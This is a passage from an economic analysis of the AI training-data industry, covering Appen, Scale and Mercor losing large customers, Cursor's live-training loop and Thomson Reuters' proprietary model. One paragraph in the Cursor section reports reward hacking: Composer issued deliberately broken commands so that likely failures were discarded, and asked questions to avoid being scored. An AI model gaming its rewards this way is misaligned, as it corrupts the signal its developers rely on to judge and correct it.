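The margin figures give some support to the bargaining argument. Appen defines gross margin as revenue less what it pays its crowd of contractors, and its margin in 2023 was 36.3%. If Google's work earned 26%, work for other customers must have earned about 41%. So the largest customer was much less profitable than the rest, as expected if size brings bargaining power. This is suggestive at best, because Google may also have ordered types of work that earn less no matter who buys them.

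At a gross margin of 26%, losing Google cost Appen about $21.5 million a year in gross profit. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) set out $13.5 million of annual savings in response, including the eventual closure of its offices in Toronto and Bellevue. Those savings would cover a little under two-thirds of the loss, and followed $60 million of savings the year before. Growth elsewhere made up much of the remainder. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) shows that revenue excluding Google rose 16% in 2024 and that the overall gross margin reached 39.3%. Total revenue fell by $38.7 million from 2023, but gross profit fell by only about $7 million.

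The table shows the company's performance from that point on, combining those results with Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and the half-year accounts Appen (2026) released in August. The 2023 figures for the China division and the net loss are calculated from the changes Appen reported a year later.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $273.0 million | $234.3 million | $230.8 million | $119.9 million |
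| China division | $34.5 million | $58.9 million | $102.9 million | $76.2 million |
| Everything else | $238.5 million | $175.4 million | $127.9 million | $43.7 million |
| Share from five largest customers | – | 67.3% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| Net loss | $118.1 million | $20.0 million | $21.8 million | $4.5 million |

Appen survived, and its losses have shrunk, but nearly all of its growth has come from China, where it increasingly serves model developers. Revenue outside China fell by $110.6 million between 2023 and 2025, and the Google contract accounts for about three-quarters of that. It fell again in the first half of 2026, by 27% from a year earlier, which Appen attributes to smaller volumes on some existing projects. Appen also says that second-quarter revenue in this part of the business grew 65% over the first quarter "outside of the largest client", which suggests that one big customer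 again held down the total.

Losing Google reduced Appen's dependence on a few customers only briefly. Its five largest customers supplied a bigger share of revenue in 2025 than in 2024, and that share has since fallen only to about two-thirds. In its annual report, Appen warns that a few large technology companies "can rapidly shift their spending priorities" and rates this risk as higher than the year before. The August accounts give one figure for generative AI revenue "excluding Google" but don't show how much Google now buys, if anything.

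### Scale and the customers that left

Appen had no say in what happened to it, but Scale's owners agreed to the deal that drove its customers away. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google, one of Meta's main competitors, was Scale's largest customer at the time. It had spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters.

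Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, but it decided to leave and spoke to several of Scale's rivals the week news of the Meta deal broke. Reuters attributed this to five people familiar with the matter, in a report carried by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, at first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but Fortune (2025) reported within days that OpenAI was phasing the work out.

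OpenAI may have left Scale even without the Meta deal. Heise's *After Meta entry*, which also relies on Reuters, reports that OpenAI had decided to leave several months earlier and that Microsoft was considering a similar move. So the deal probably explains Google's exit better than it explains OpenAI's, and the change of ownership probably didn't cause all the damage to Scale.

A discount could hardly have kept Google. A lab's fear of what Meta might learn through Scale reduces the value of the deal. Suppose it cuts the surplus in the bargaining example from 100 to 50. The lab can get 60 elsewhere, so Scale could keep it only by selling below cost. Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, argued that Scale was "one of the only providers capable of serving customers at volume", which would make b low. A shortage of alternatives may have slowed some departures, but Google evidently thought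 it had other options.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff about a month after the deal. Unlike Appen's shareholders, Scale's got something in exchange, because Meta's purchase valued the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation of $14 billion.

Some of the customers Scale lost seem to have kept or resumed a smaller relationship with it. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which Faisal describes as serving labs including OpenAI and Google. Faisal draws on a Business Insider report and gives no sums. Contrary Research says OpenAI and Google ended their contracts with Scale, while Faisal writes that several longtime clients paused their business, so the break may have been less complete than it looked in 2025.

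Scale is aiming for more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026, which would be a record if its 2024 figure is right. Reaching that target wouldn't mean the labs had come back, because Scale also builds AI applications for companies. That business is on course to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

### Mercor's breach and Meta's pause

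Mercor lost a customer because of a security failure. In March 2026 it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which attackers get into a company through software or services from a supplier. Wired reported that Meta then paused its work with Mercor, and 茄子 wrote on 22 July that the pause was still in force.

Mercor hasn't disclosed how much Meta was spending, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss was, but it did not stop Mercor from growing. Foody claimed in July that annualized revenue had doubled in four months, so the doubling began at about the time Meta left. Investors were discussing a $20 billion valuation during the pause, and Dina reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all customers. For a firm growing this quickly, losing even one of the biggest technology companies can be a setback of a few months.

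The breach could have hurt Mercor much more, because every lab wants to keep its training methods secret. If it had frightened Mercor's other customers as much as it frightened Meta, several would have left together, and having more labs as customers would have given Mercor little protection. Scale's customers did leave together, since most of them compete with Meta. In the earlier example, if two customers worth 30 each leave, the firm's revenue falls to 40 and its gross profit to 13.2, and it makes a loss of 11.8, compared with 2 if only one leaves. A risk estimate that assumes customers decide independently will therefore be too low.

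### How contractors absorb the loss

When the customer worth 30 left the firm in the example, the firm's gross profit fell by only 9.9. The other 20.1 was money the firm would have paid to contractors. Labelling firms can survive sudden cancellations partly because two-thirds of the loss falls on contractors, whom they don't have to keep paying.

*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. At that rate Mercor would pay them roughly $1.5 billion a year, a little more than two-thirds of the $2 billion in annualized revenue it reported for June.

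硅星人 describes one of these contractors under the pseudonym Katya. She had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the job, and she was unemployed when Mercor recruited her. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics for a chatbot. She liked the work and the pay, and began saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The project was paused after she had worked for two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Managers called the customer only "the client", so Katya never learned which company it was.

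Mercor soon offered Katya other work. One later project was almost identical to the first, except that she also had to write questions the model would get wrong, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The bargaining formula fits this case too, with Mercor as the buyer and Katya as a seller who has no good alternative. It isn't clear whether the client was paying less or Mercor was keeping more of the payment.

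Her experience seems to be common. The reporter interviewed more than 30 workers in the data business, and nearly all described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on, though people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A tax specialist with four firms competing for her time could refuse such terms. If labs need ever scarcer experts, as Foody and Chen argue, firms will find it harder to make workers bear the cost of cancelled projects. They may have to promise a minimum number of hours, which they would still have to pay for after a customer left.

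### When one firm's loss is another's gain

The main counterargument is that when a customer leaves a labelling firm, its money usually stays in the industry. Google was about to increase its spending with Scale by a third when it left, and it immediately began looking for other firms to do the work. The chief executive of Labelbox told Reuters that he expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from Scale's departing customers. According to Arpu, Handshake said that demand from the top labs had tripled overnight. Both firms have an incentive to exaggerate such gains, but Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has since reached nearly $1 billion, so demand for its work does appear to have risen, even if by less than it said.

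A lost order can harm one labelling firm without harming the industry if the work goes to a competitor. For example, two copies of the firm from the earlier example would each have revenue of 100 and a profit of 8. If a lab moves an order worth 30 from one to the other, the firm that loses the order makes a loss of 1.9. The firm that wins it has revenue of 130, gross profit of 42.9 and, if its overheads stay at 25, a profit of 17.9. The firms' combined profit is still 16, so the move would hardly affect someone who owned half of each, but it would put someone who owned only the losing firm in trouble. If the lab had cancelled the order instead, the firms' combined profit would have fallen to 6.1.

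Labs also tend to use several suppliers at once. Google alone has bought from Appen, Scale, Surge and Mercor. This makes it easier for a new firm to win a first order, and a firm that loses one lab's business can look for work at another. But it also gives the lab a better alternative in every negotiation. Suppose the second firm in the example had to offer a 10% discount to win the order worth 30. It would bill 27 for work that still costs 20.1, and the two firms' combined profit would fall by almost a fifth, from 16 to 13, for the same amount of data. Mercor's rising gross margin suggests that lower profit hasn't been the main effect of using several suppliers so far, at least for Mercor.

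Growth can also make up for the loss of a large customer. A firm that loses 30% of its revenue recovers it once its remaining customers spend 43% more. Mercor's customers have been increasing their spending much faster than that. Appen's other customers increased theirs by 16% in the year Google left, which is why the same kind of loss did Appen more lasting harm. New buyers are also appearing. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab already buy from Mercor, and Appen's China division grew by 80% in a year, partly by helping Chinese technology companies expand abroad.

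None of this would help if the labs all cut back together. The Information describes labelling firms as important but not "absolutely crucial", and notes that their customers have reduced spending from time to time. The three cases here don't show an industry-wide cutback. At least some of Scale's customers left because they were worried about Meta's ownership, and Meta paused its work with Mercor over security. Google gave Appen no public reason beyond its strategic review, so a lower need for Appen's kind of data may have played a part.

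The pessimists therefore have a good case about individual firms and a weaker one about the industry's total sales. The risk to individual firms may matter more to an investor, because the $20 billion valuation is for Mercor alone. If Mercor's largest customer moved to Surge or Handshake, Mercor's shareholders could lose a large part of their investment even if the labs spent as much as ever on human data.

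## The case for keeping data and building products with it

A company that builds its own product with its data doesn't have to wait for a lab's next order. On this view, it also earns more from the data this way than by selling it. The product makes profits for as long as customers keep paying, and their use of it produces new data. A labelling firm gets one payment for a batch of custom data and then has to make another.

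The argument for keeping data and building products with it applies best to proprietary data, and most labelling firms have no other business that would generate such data. They make data for customers, often under contracts that give the customers the rights to it, although some are now trying to build products too.

### How use improves a product

A company whose program suggests code, for example, can record whether programmers accept, rewrite or delete each suggestion. It usually gets the right to do so through its terms of service, in what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call an implicit data exchange. The company then scores each suggestion, high if it survives in the finished code and low if the programmer deletes it. It trains the model on these scores and releases the new version if it does better in tests. The better product attracts more programmers, and the company uses their reactions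 to train the next version.

The value of this loop depends on how strong each step is. Suppose 10% more data makes the product 1% better, and a product that is 1% better attracts 2% more users. If an advertising campaign brings in 10% more users, the loop adds another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. That is useful but won't put the firm far ahead of its competitors. If the same improvement attracted 8% more users, the total would be 50%. The effect probably weakens as a firm grows, because the millionth example of a common mistake improves a model less than the first.

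The data also has to be scarce. If competitors can buy or collect something similar, they can make the same improvement, and free public datasets often serve as a substitute. The data must improve the product measurably, since even a large archive may add little to what a general model can already do. And the firm needs customers, capital for training and engineers to do it.

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explained why customers and capital can matter more than the invention itself. He argued that inventors often earn less than their imitators because, when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever holds the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lost the lead within about six years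 to competitors such as General Electric, which already had sales and service networks in hospitals.

Training data is also easy to copy once the buyer has it. A lab that buys a banker's worked examples already has computing power, engineers and a very large number of users, and the labelling firm has none of these. It follows from Teece's argument that the lab will keep most of the profit. By the same argument, a company that owns a scarce archive may earn little from it if another company controls the customers.

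### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has run this loop at least twice. It first did so for Tab, a feature that predicts what a programmer will type next. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect reactions to it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

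Cursor later did something similar for Composer, its model for longer coding jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version if it passes.

Cursor goes to this trouble because it has real users, whereas the environments that labelling firms sell have to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments have worked very well, but that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. 硅星人 similarly write that any environment stops receiving feedback from the business it copies once the supplier has frozen it.

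In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't say how many five-hour cycles these modest gains took.

Live training also gave the model new ways to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards. A firm that only buys its data would be less likely to see such failures in real use, but it would also have less need for engineers who can fix them within days.

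Composer's quality came only partly from users' reactions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi 2.5, a model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, lets anyone download. Cursor trained it further on a large body of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, at a price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The previous version scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test Cursor made partly from its own engineering problems, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Of these results, only the A/B test isolates what live use added.

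Cursor lacked computing power. In August 2026 it completed its sale to Elon Musk's SpaceX for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) told customers that the sale gave it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", meaning the chips that train models. In July, Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division had already trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor. Cursor says the two have since trained Grok 4.7 together on a new and larger base model.

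This fits Teece's argument well. Cursor had users, data and engineers, but to go further it needed an asset that only a few companies have. Its owners still did very well, since the $60 billion price was six times Mercor's latest valuation at the time. The price doesn't show what Cursor's data was worth, though, because SpaceX was also buying a popular product and its paying subscribers.

### Driving fleets

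Self-driving car companies were using data from their products to improve them before language model companies were. A car records what its cameras see and how the driver or the software responds, and the company trains its software on the recordings, especially those of rare or badly handled situations. Tesla's customers pay for the cars that collect its data, while Waymo pays for its own fleet and earns fares from it. Figure and other robot makers hope to improve their robots in the same way.

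Waymo has published evidence that more driving data helps if computing power grows with it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models on 500,000 hours of driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The models' predictions and their driving in simulation improved steadily as the computing budget rose. But the best use of a larger budget was to enlarge the model about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. A company with a lot of recordings and little computing power would therefore waste much of its data.

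Even companies with their own fleets look for data elsewhere. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024) point out in *Selling Training Data* that Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, supplements its own vehicles' recordings with data from fleet partners and carmakers. When Wayve moved into the United States, it trained its existing model on extra American driving so that the model could handle situations such as four-way stops. What the model had already learned determined which new data was useful.

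Huang and colleagues also show how a firm with its own data can get more out of the data it buys. In their example, an AI company has a filter for harmful content that wrongly blocks 20 of every 100 safe answers and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 70% of the time. A seller offers a dataset that corrects 55% of the wrongly blocked answers and all of the harmful ones let through, which raises accuracy to 95.5%. But the company can first reset its filter to let everything through. The filter's accuracy drops to 50%, but every mistake is now a harmful answer let through, which the dataset corrects, so the filter and dataset together are right every time.

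Knowing that buyers can do this, the seller stops offering cheaper, partial datasets and sells one complete dataset at a single price. In the example, this costs the seller only about 3% of its revenue. So owning data gives the buyer some bargaining power, but it doesn't make outside data cheap.

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, the Practical Law guides, the tax service Checkpoint and the Reuters news archive. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, a language model trained on this material. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has used less than 10% of its content so far.

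*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a model from China's Alibaba that others can download and modify. They first changed the model's values and behaviour to suit the company, then trained it on more text while rehearsing older skills so that it wouldn't forget them. Next they showed it pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on research tasks, rewarding citations that supported the claims they were attached to.

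Hundreds of Thomson Reuters lawyers and tax specialists helped decide what to train the company's model for, wrote many thousands of good answers and judged the results, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026). For one test they also listed what a good answer should contain, which is in effect a rubric. Thomson Reuters already employed these experts, whereas a lab would have bought much of this work from a labelling firm.

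Thomson Reuters spent $40 million on the project, of which the final training run cost less than $450,000, or about 1%. The rest went on staff, experts, outside vendors, experiments and infrastructure. The company had also bought much of the engineering skill it needed. Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* traces the project to the 2024 purchase of Safe Sign Technologies, a British startup whose team now leads the company's research on legal AI.

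The table gives some of the scores Chen and colleagues report, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (starting point) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Legal research | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Harvey's legal agent test | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Thomson improved on its starting point in almost every area except coding, with the largest gains on long legal tasks. On legal research, where all the models had the same tools, the improvement was only 1.6 points. Training on an archive seems to help much more with some jobs than with others. The company ran these tests itself and designed several of them.

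In a separate blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its lead was clear on legal questions, but the results on general questions were mixed. Thomson could also search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems could search only the web. The study is therefore good evidence that the archive makes a better product, but weaker evidence that it makes a better model.

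LawNext describes a fairer comparison, in which Thomson Reuters gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same content. Thomson still outperformed both, which supports the company's claim that training on the archive adds something that searching it does not. But in the table, the stronger Opus 4.8 outperforms Thomson on legal research, so a better general model can make up the difference.

Thomson Reuters also leaves out a step of the loop. Its *Meet Thomson* says the company doesn't train Thomson on customers' work, although the launch statement allows for customers who explicitly consent. Law firms have to protect their clients' secrets, so this restriction probably helps sales. But it also means that heavier use of the product doesn't automatically improve the model. The company's experts have to recreate the tasks instead, which costs money every time. Its advantage comes from its archive,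 its experts and its many existing subscribers, rather than from the loop.

The first product to use Thomson is a tool that puts up to 100 questions to as many as 10,000 documents. It is part of CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. CoCounsel still uses other companies' models for many tasks, and Xira names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as suppliers. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer, expects Thomson to take over a growing share of the work. He has also begun talking to large law firms about licensing the model directly, which would let the company sell what it learned from the archive without handing over the archive.

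### Selling data and using it too

An owner can also sell its data and build products with it, because selling a copy doesn't use the data up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most licences for existing content are non-exclusive and that the owner keeps the rights. Reddit collects about $60 million a year from Google for its users' posts and also licenses them to OpenAI. It uses the same posts in Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from the site's discussions. Users write new posts every day, which gives Google a reason to keep paying.

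Reddit earns far more from advertising, about $1.2 billion in 2024, than from licensing its data. A 5% fall in advertising revenue would cost it as much as Google pays for the licence. That could happen if people read Reddit's advice in AI-generated answers and stop visiting the site. Fewer visitors would probably also write fewer posts, which would make the data less valuable. Whether the deal is good for Reddit depends on how much of this would have happened without it.

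A Chinese app founder faced the same choice on a smaller scale. 硅星人 reports that the founder, who had a lot of data on how people use AI applications, asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading. The friend advised the founder to stop making products and sell data. The company was already profitable, but the prices were tempting. A record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan. Selling 10,000 of the cheaper records would bring in 10 to 30 million yuan.

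Suppose the founder could sell the data for 20 million yuan, and the app makes a profit of 8 million a year. If a lab's model learned enough from the data to take half the app's business, the sale would cover five years of lost profit. After that the founder would be worse off. But if several other apps hold similar data, refusing to sell won't protect this one, because the lab can buy from a competitor, so it would make sense to sell early. The advice to sell is therefore better for owners of ordinary data than for owners of rare data.

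DeepSeek wants data, so a friend who works there isn't a neutral adviser. Later sales may not fetch the price of the first. 硅星人 reports that a lab can rework 100,000 records into 300,000, and the lab then has little reason to buy the same material again. An owner who closed the app to sell its data would soon run out of new records.

| | Selling data | Building a product with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Project fees or licence payments, mostly from a few AI developers | Subscriptions, usage fees or advertising, usually from many customers |
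| Main costs | Experts and checking for custom data; little extra for data that already exists | Engineers, computing, sales and often outside models |
| Timing | Money arrives soon after delivery | Years of spending may come first |
| Main risk | A lab cancels, finds another supplier or no longer needs the data | The product fails, a general model catches up or a model supplier withdraws |
| What is left after a sale | For custom data, often only the experience and the network of experts; for a non-exclusive licence, the data too | The data, the customer and, where customers allow it, new records of use |

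### Where product owners are vulnerable

The best-known warning is BloombergGPT, a language model. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained it from scratch and described it in March 2023. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues reported in *BloombergGPT* training it on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from the company's archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

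OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). GPT-4 was a much larger general model without access to Bloomberg's archive, but it did better on the harder task, answering questions that required calculations from financial reports. It got roughly three-quarters right, while BloombergGPT had scored 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people and companies.

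Thomson Reuters has partly avoided this problem by starting from a model someone else trained. It has switched to a better base model nearly half a dozen times, whereas Bloomberg would have had to train a new one from scratch. But general models are still catching up quickly. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out two months before Thomson and scores 78.1 on the same legal average, against Thomson's 78.4. A competitor could have matched almost all of the gain from the archive just by choosing a newer model. Thomson Reuters could apply its training to GLM-5.2 next, but its advantage will last only if the archive still adds several points to a stronger model.

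Products can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as high prices or weak sales. Suppose an owner can sell the exclusive rights to a dataset for $20 million, or spend $10 million on a product with a 30% chance of earning $100 million. Both options are worth $20 million on average, but the product has a 70% chance of losing $10 million. That loss could bankrupt a startup, whereas Thomson Reuters can afford several such attempts.

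Owners may also depend on the same labs that labelling firms sell to. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience with Musk's other companies. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) adds a commercial reason. OpenAI's models answer a large stream of programming questions from Cursor's users, and SpaceX could use those answers to train Grok.

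IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of this. Even so, its owner's data loop had become a reason for a supplier to leave. Anthropic had earlier restricted access for Windsurf, another code editor, when OpenAI tried to buy it. In both cases the threat to supply followed an actual or attempted change of ownership, much as Scale's customers left after Meta bought its stake.

*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mind in early December and agreed to keep its models in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. A Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), also reports the reversal. Grok Build's dependence on OpenAI now looks less dangerous than it did in September, but it still relies on a competitor's willingness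 to renew.

Data licences can create a similar dependence. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that once a company builds its systems around such credits, switching to another supplier becomes expensive.

A product owner that loses a model supplier is usually in a better position than a labelling firm that loses a big customer. If Cursor had lost OpenAI as a supplier, it would have kept its subscribers, its own models and access to Anthropic's Claude, and programmers could have connected to OpenAI through their own accounts. Appen lost 30% of its revenue when Google left.

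## Who keeps the data, and can it be sold twice?

Cursor still has its users' reactions after training a model on them. A labelling firm that completes an order may not own the data afterwards, or it may own a dataset that it can license to other labs. Optimists and pessimists about these firms disagree partly over which outcome is normal. A firm that can resell its data can earn money from it without much further labour, while other firms have to keep finding more expert hours to bill.

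### What a second sale is worth

Economists call data non-rival because one lab can train on a dataset and leave just as much for others. A tax lawyer's time is rival, because an hour spent on OpenAI's tasks cannot be spent on Google's. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti analysed some consequences of this in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's summary of the paper, non-rivalry produces increasing returns to scale but also creates a tension between what is profitable for the data's owner and what is best for society.

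Suppose a dataset costs $1 million to make, and four labs would each pay $0.6 million for a shared copy. One lab's payment wouldn't cover the cost, but together they pay $2.4 million, which leaves the firm a profit of $1.4 million. If one lab wants the data to itself, it has to offer more than $2.4 million, because the firm could earn that much by selling to all four. The $1 million doesn't affect this comparison, since the firm spends it either way.

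The lab would pay that much only if keeping the data from its rivals were worth at least another $1.8 million to it. Invisible Technologies, which sells RL environments, argues that an environment any competitor can license gives a lab no advantage. The company benefits if labs believe this, but some labs do seem to pay for exclusivity. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business for the research group Epoch AI, and two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The break-even price in the example is also four times the shared price. The reported premium is therefore about what a seller would need if it otherwise expected four or five buyers, though two founders' estimates are weak evidence.

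The example also shows that the firm's interests can conflict with society's. If one lab offers $2.5 million for exclusive access, the firm should accept. The other three labs then go without data that would cost almost nothing to copy, or pay someone else to make something similar.

Before the dataset exists, the firm has to guess how many labs will buy it. If each of the four has a 50% chance of buying, expected revenue is only $1.2 million. The firm makes an average profit of $0.2 million, but there is a 31% chance that it sells one copy or none and loses money. Any exclusive deal agreed in advance for more than $1.2 million would bring in more on average and be much safer. A firm short of cash may therefore sell exclusivity quite cheaply.

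The pricing changes if the data is made to one buyer's specification and nobody else wants it, perhaps because it corrects a fault found only in one lab's model. The data is still non-rival, but the extra copies have no buyers, so the firm loses no sales by promising exclusivity and has none to charge for. Before starting work, the lowest price it would accept is the $1 million cost, and at a gross margin of 33% it would charge $1.5 million. It also needs a signed order before it starts, because once it has spent the money, it can't sell the data to anyone else and would be better off accepting $0.2 million than throwing the data away.

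Much custom data probably falls between these cases. If a second lab would pay $0.3 million for a version that costs $0.1 million to adapt, an exclusive deal with the first lab costs the firm $0.2 million in lost profit. The firm should add at least that much to the first lab's price.

If the firm sells the $1.5 million order and then licenses the same data to another lab for $0.6 million at little extra cost, its gross margin rises from 33% to 52%. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 56% for 2030. Selling some data several times would be a much easier way to reach that than cutting labour costs enough on every custom order.

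Owners of existing content already license the same material to several AI companies. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list deals between the picture library Shutterstock and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple at $25 million to $30 million each. If all four paid within that range, the total was at least $100 million. But Shutterstock had already built its library for other customers, while a labelling firm has to pay experts before it has anything to license.

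### Selling data the buyer hasn't seen

The risk that a buyer will inspect data and copy it is an extreme case of a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't know what information is worth without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, they no longer need to pay for it.

If buyers can't inspect a dataset before they pay, sellers of good data get less than it is worth. Suppose half the datasets on offer are worth $1 million to a lab and the other half $0.2 million. A lab that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $0.6 million. A firm that spends $0.8 million making a good dataset loses money at that price and stops making them, which leaves only the bad ones for sale.

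The simplest remedy is to let buyers check a sample. Mercor promises same-day sample tasks from any dataset in its catalogue, *Off-the-shelf data*. It also gives everyone a larger sample, *APEX–Agents*, which contains 480 banking, consulting and law tasks with reference outputs and rubrics, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. The commercial version has 2,620 tasks in eight fields. Giving away a small part costs the firm little and lets a lab check the standard of the work. If 10% of the tasks in a dataset are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one faulty task. This check only works if the lab chooses the sample at random, because a seller would naturally choose its best tasks.

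A lab can't tell from a sample how much the full dataset will improve its model. To measure this, it can run an ablation, in which it trains one copy of a model with the new data and another without it, then compares them on tasks absent from both training sets. 硅星人 reports that Chinese labs have begun to do this and to calculate the return on the data they buy. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

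A trial run can cost more than the data it tests. Barber and Denain report from interviews that an RL task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and they cite Mechanize's estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. At that rate, a trial with 500 tasks would use $1.2 million of computing to test data that would usually sell for at most $1 million. A lab can save money by testing on a smaller model, but that model learns nothing from a task if it fails every attempt, so the test may underrate data that would help the full-sized model.

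Pilot orders are a cheaper compromise. A lab might pay $50,000 for a first batch before committing to $1 million. If the lab keeps the batch and never orders again, the firm has still been paid for its work. If the batch is good, both sides have a reason to deal honestly, because the larger order is worth more to them than cheating on the first.

Contracts can also let a buyer inspect the data but not keep it without paying. In Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a template on a British government procurement site, the customer has five business days to request revisions, and using the data productively counts as accepting it. Appen also guarantees for 90 days that its work meets industry standards, and promises to redo faulty work or refund the fee. This arrangement suits custom data because the lab commits to the order before there is any data to copy.

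The origin of training data is harder to check than its quality. *State of Data* (2026), an AI Engineer article based on a talk by Sean Cai, reports his allegation that suppliers routinely pass off exercises written by experts as records of real work. Cai gives no figures, and he benefits if labs distrust manufactured tasks, because he helps companies make money from their own data. But inspecting the data would not easily show whether he is right. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas make a similar point about licensing rights and consent, which a lab can't verify by reading the data.

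### Why one price can beat a tailored menu

If these problems are solved, a firm with a dataset that many buyers want could offer a cheap version that fixes a few weaknesses and an expensive one that fixes everything, much as airlines sell economy and business class. Huang and colleagues found, in their example of a filter for harmful content, that this can fail when buyers adjust their own models to get more out of the cheap version.

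The seller faces three types of buyer, A, B and C. It knows how common each type is but can't tell which type a given buyer is. If the buyers couldn't adjust their filters, the menu below would be the seller's best. A price of 0.10 is the value of ten more right answers in every hundred.

| Intended buyer | Share of buyers | Safe answers wrongly blocked: share corrected | Harmful answers let through: share corrected | Price |
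|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 20% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 37.5% | 55% | 100% | 0.26 |
| C | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

The average revenue per buyer is 0.31. Buyer A has the filter described earlier, which is right 70% of the time. The dataset meant for A raises that to 80% and costs 0.10, so A ends up with 0.70 after paying. The dataset meant for B would raise A's accuracy to 95.5% but costs 0.26, which would leave A with 0.695. A therefore buys the dataset meant for A.

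But if A first resets its filter to let everything through, B's dataset makes it right every time, and A ends up with 0.74. Buyers of types B and C can do the same, so B's dataset is as good as the complete one for anyone who knows how to use it. If the seller kept the same menu, everyone would buy B's version and revenue would fall to 0.26.

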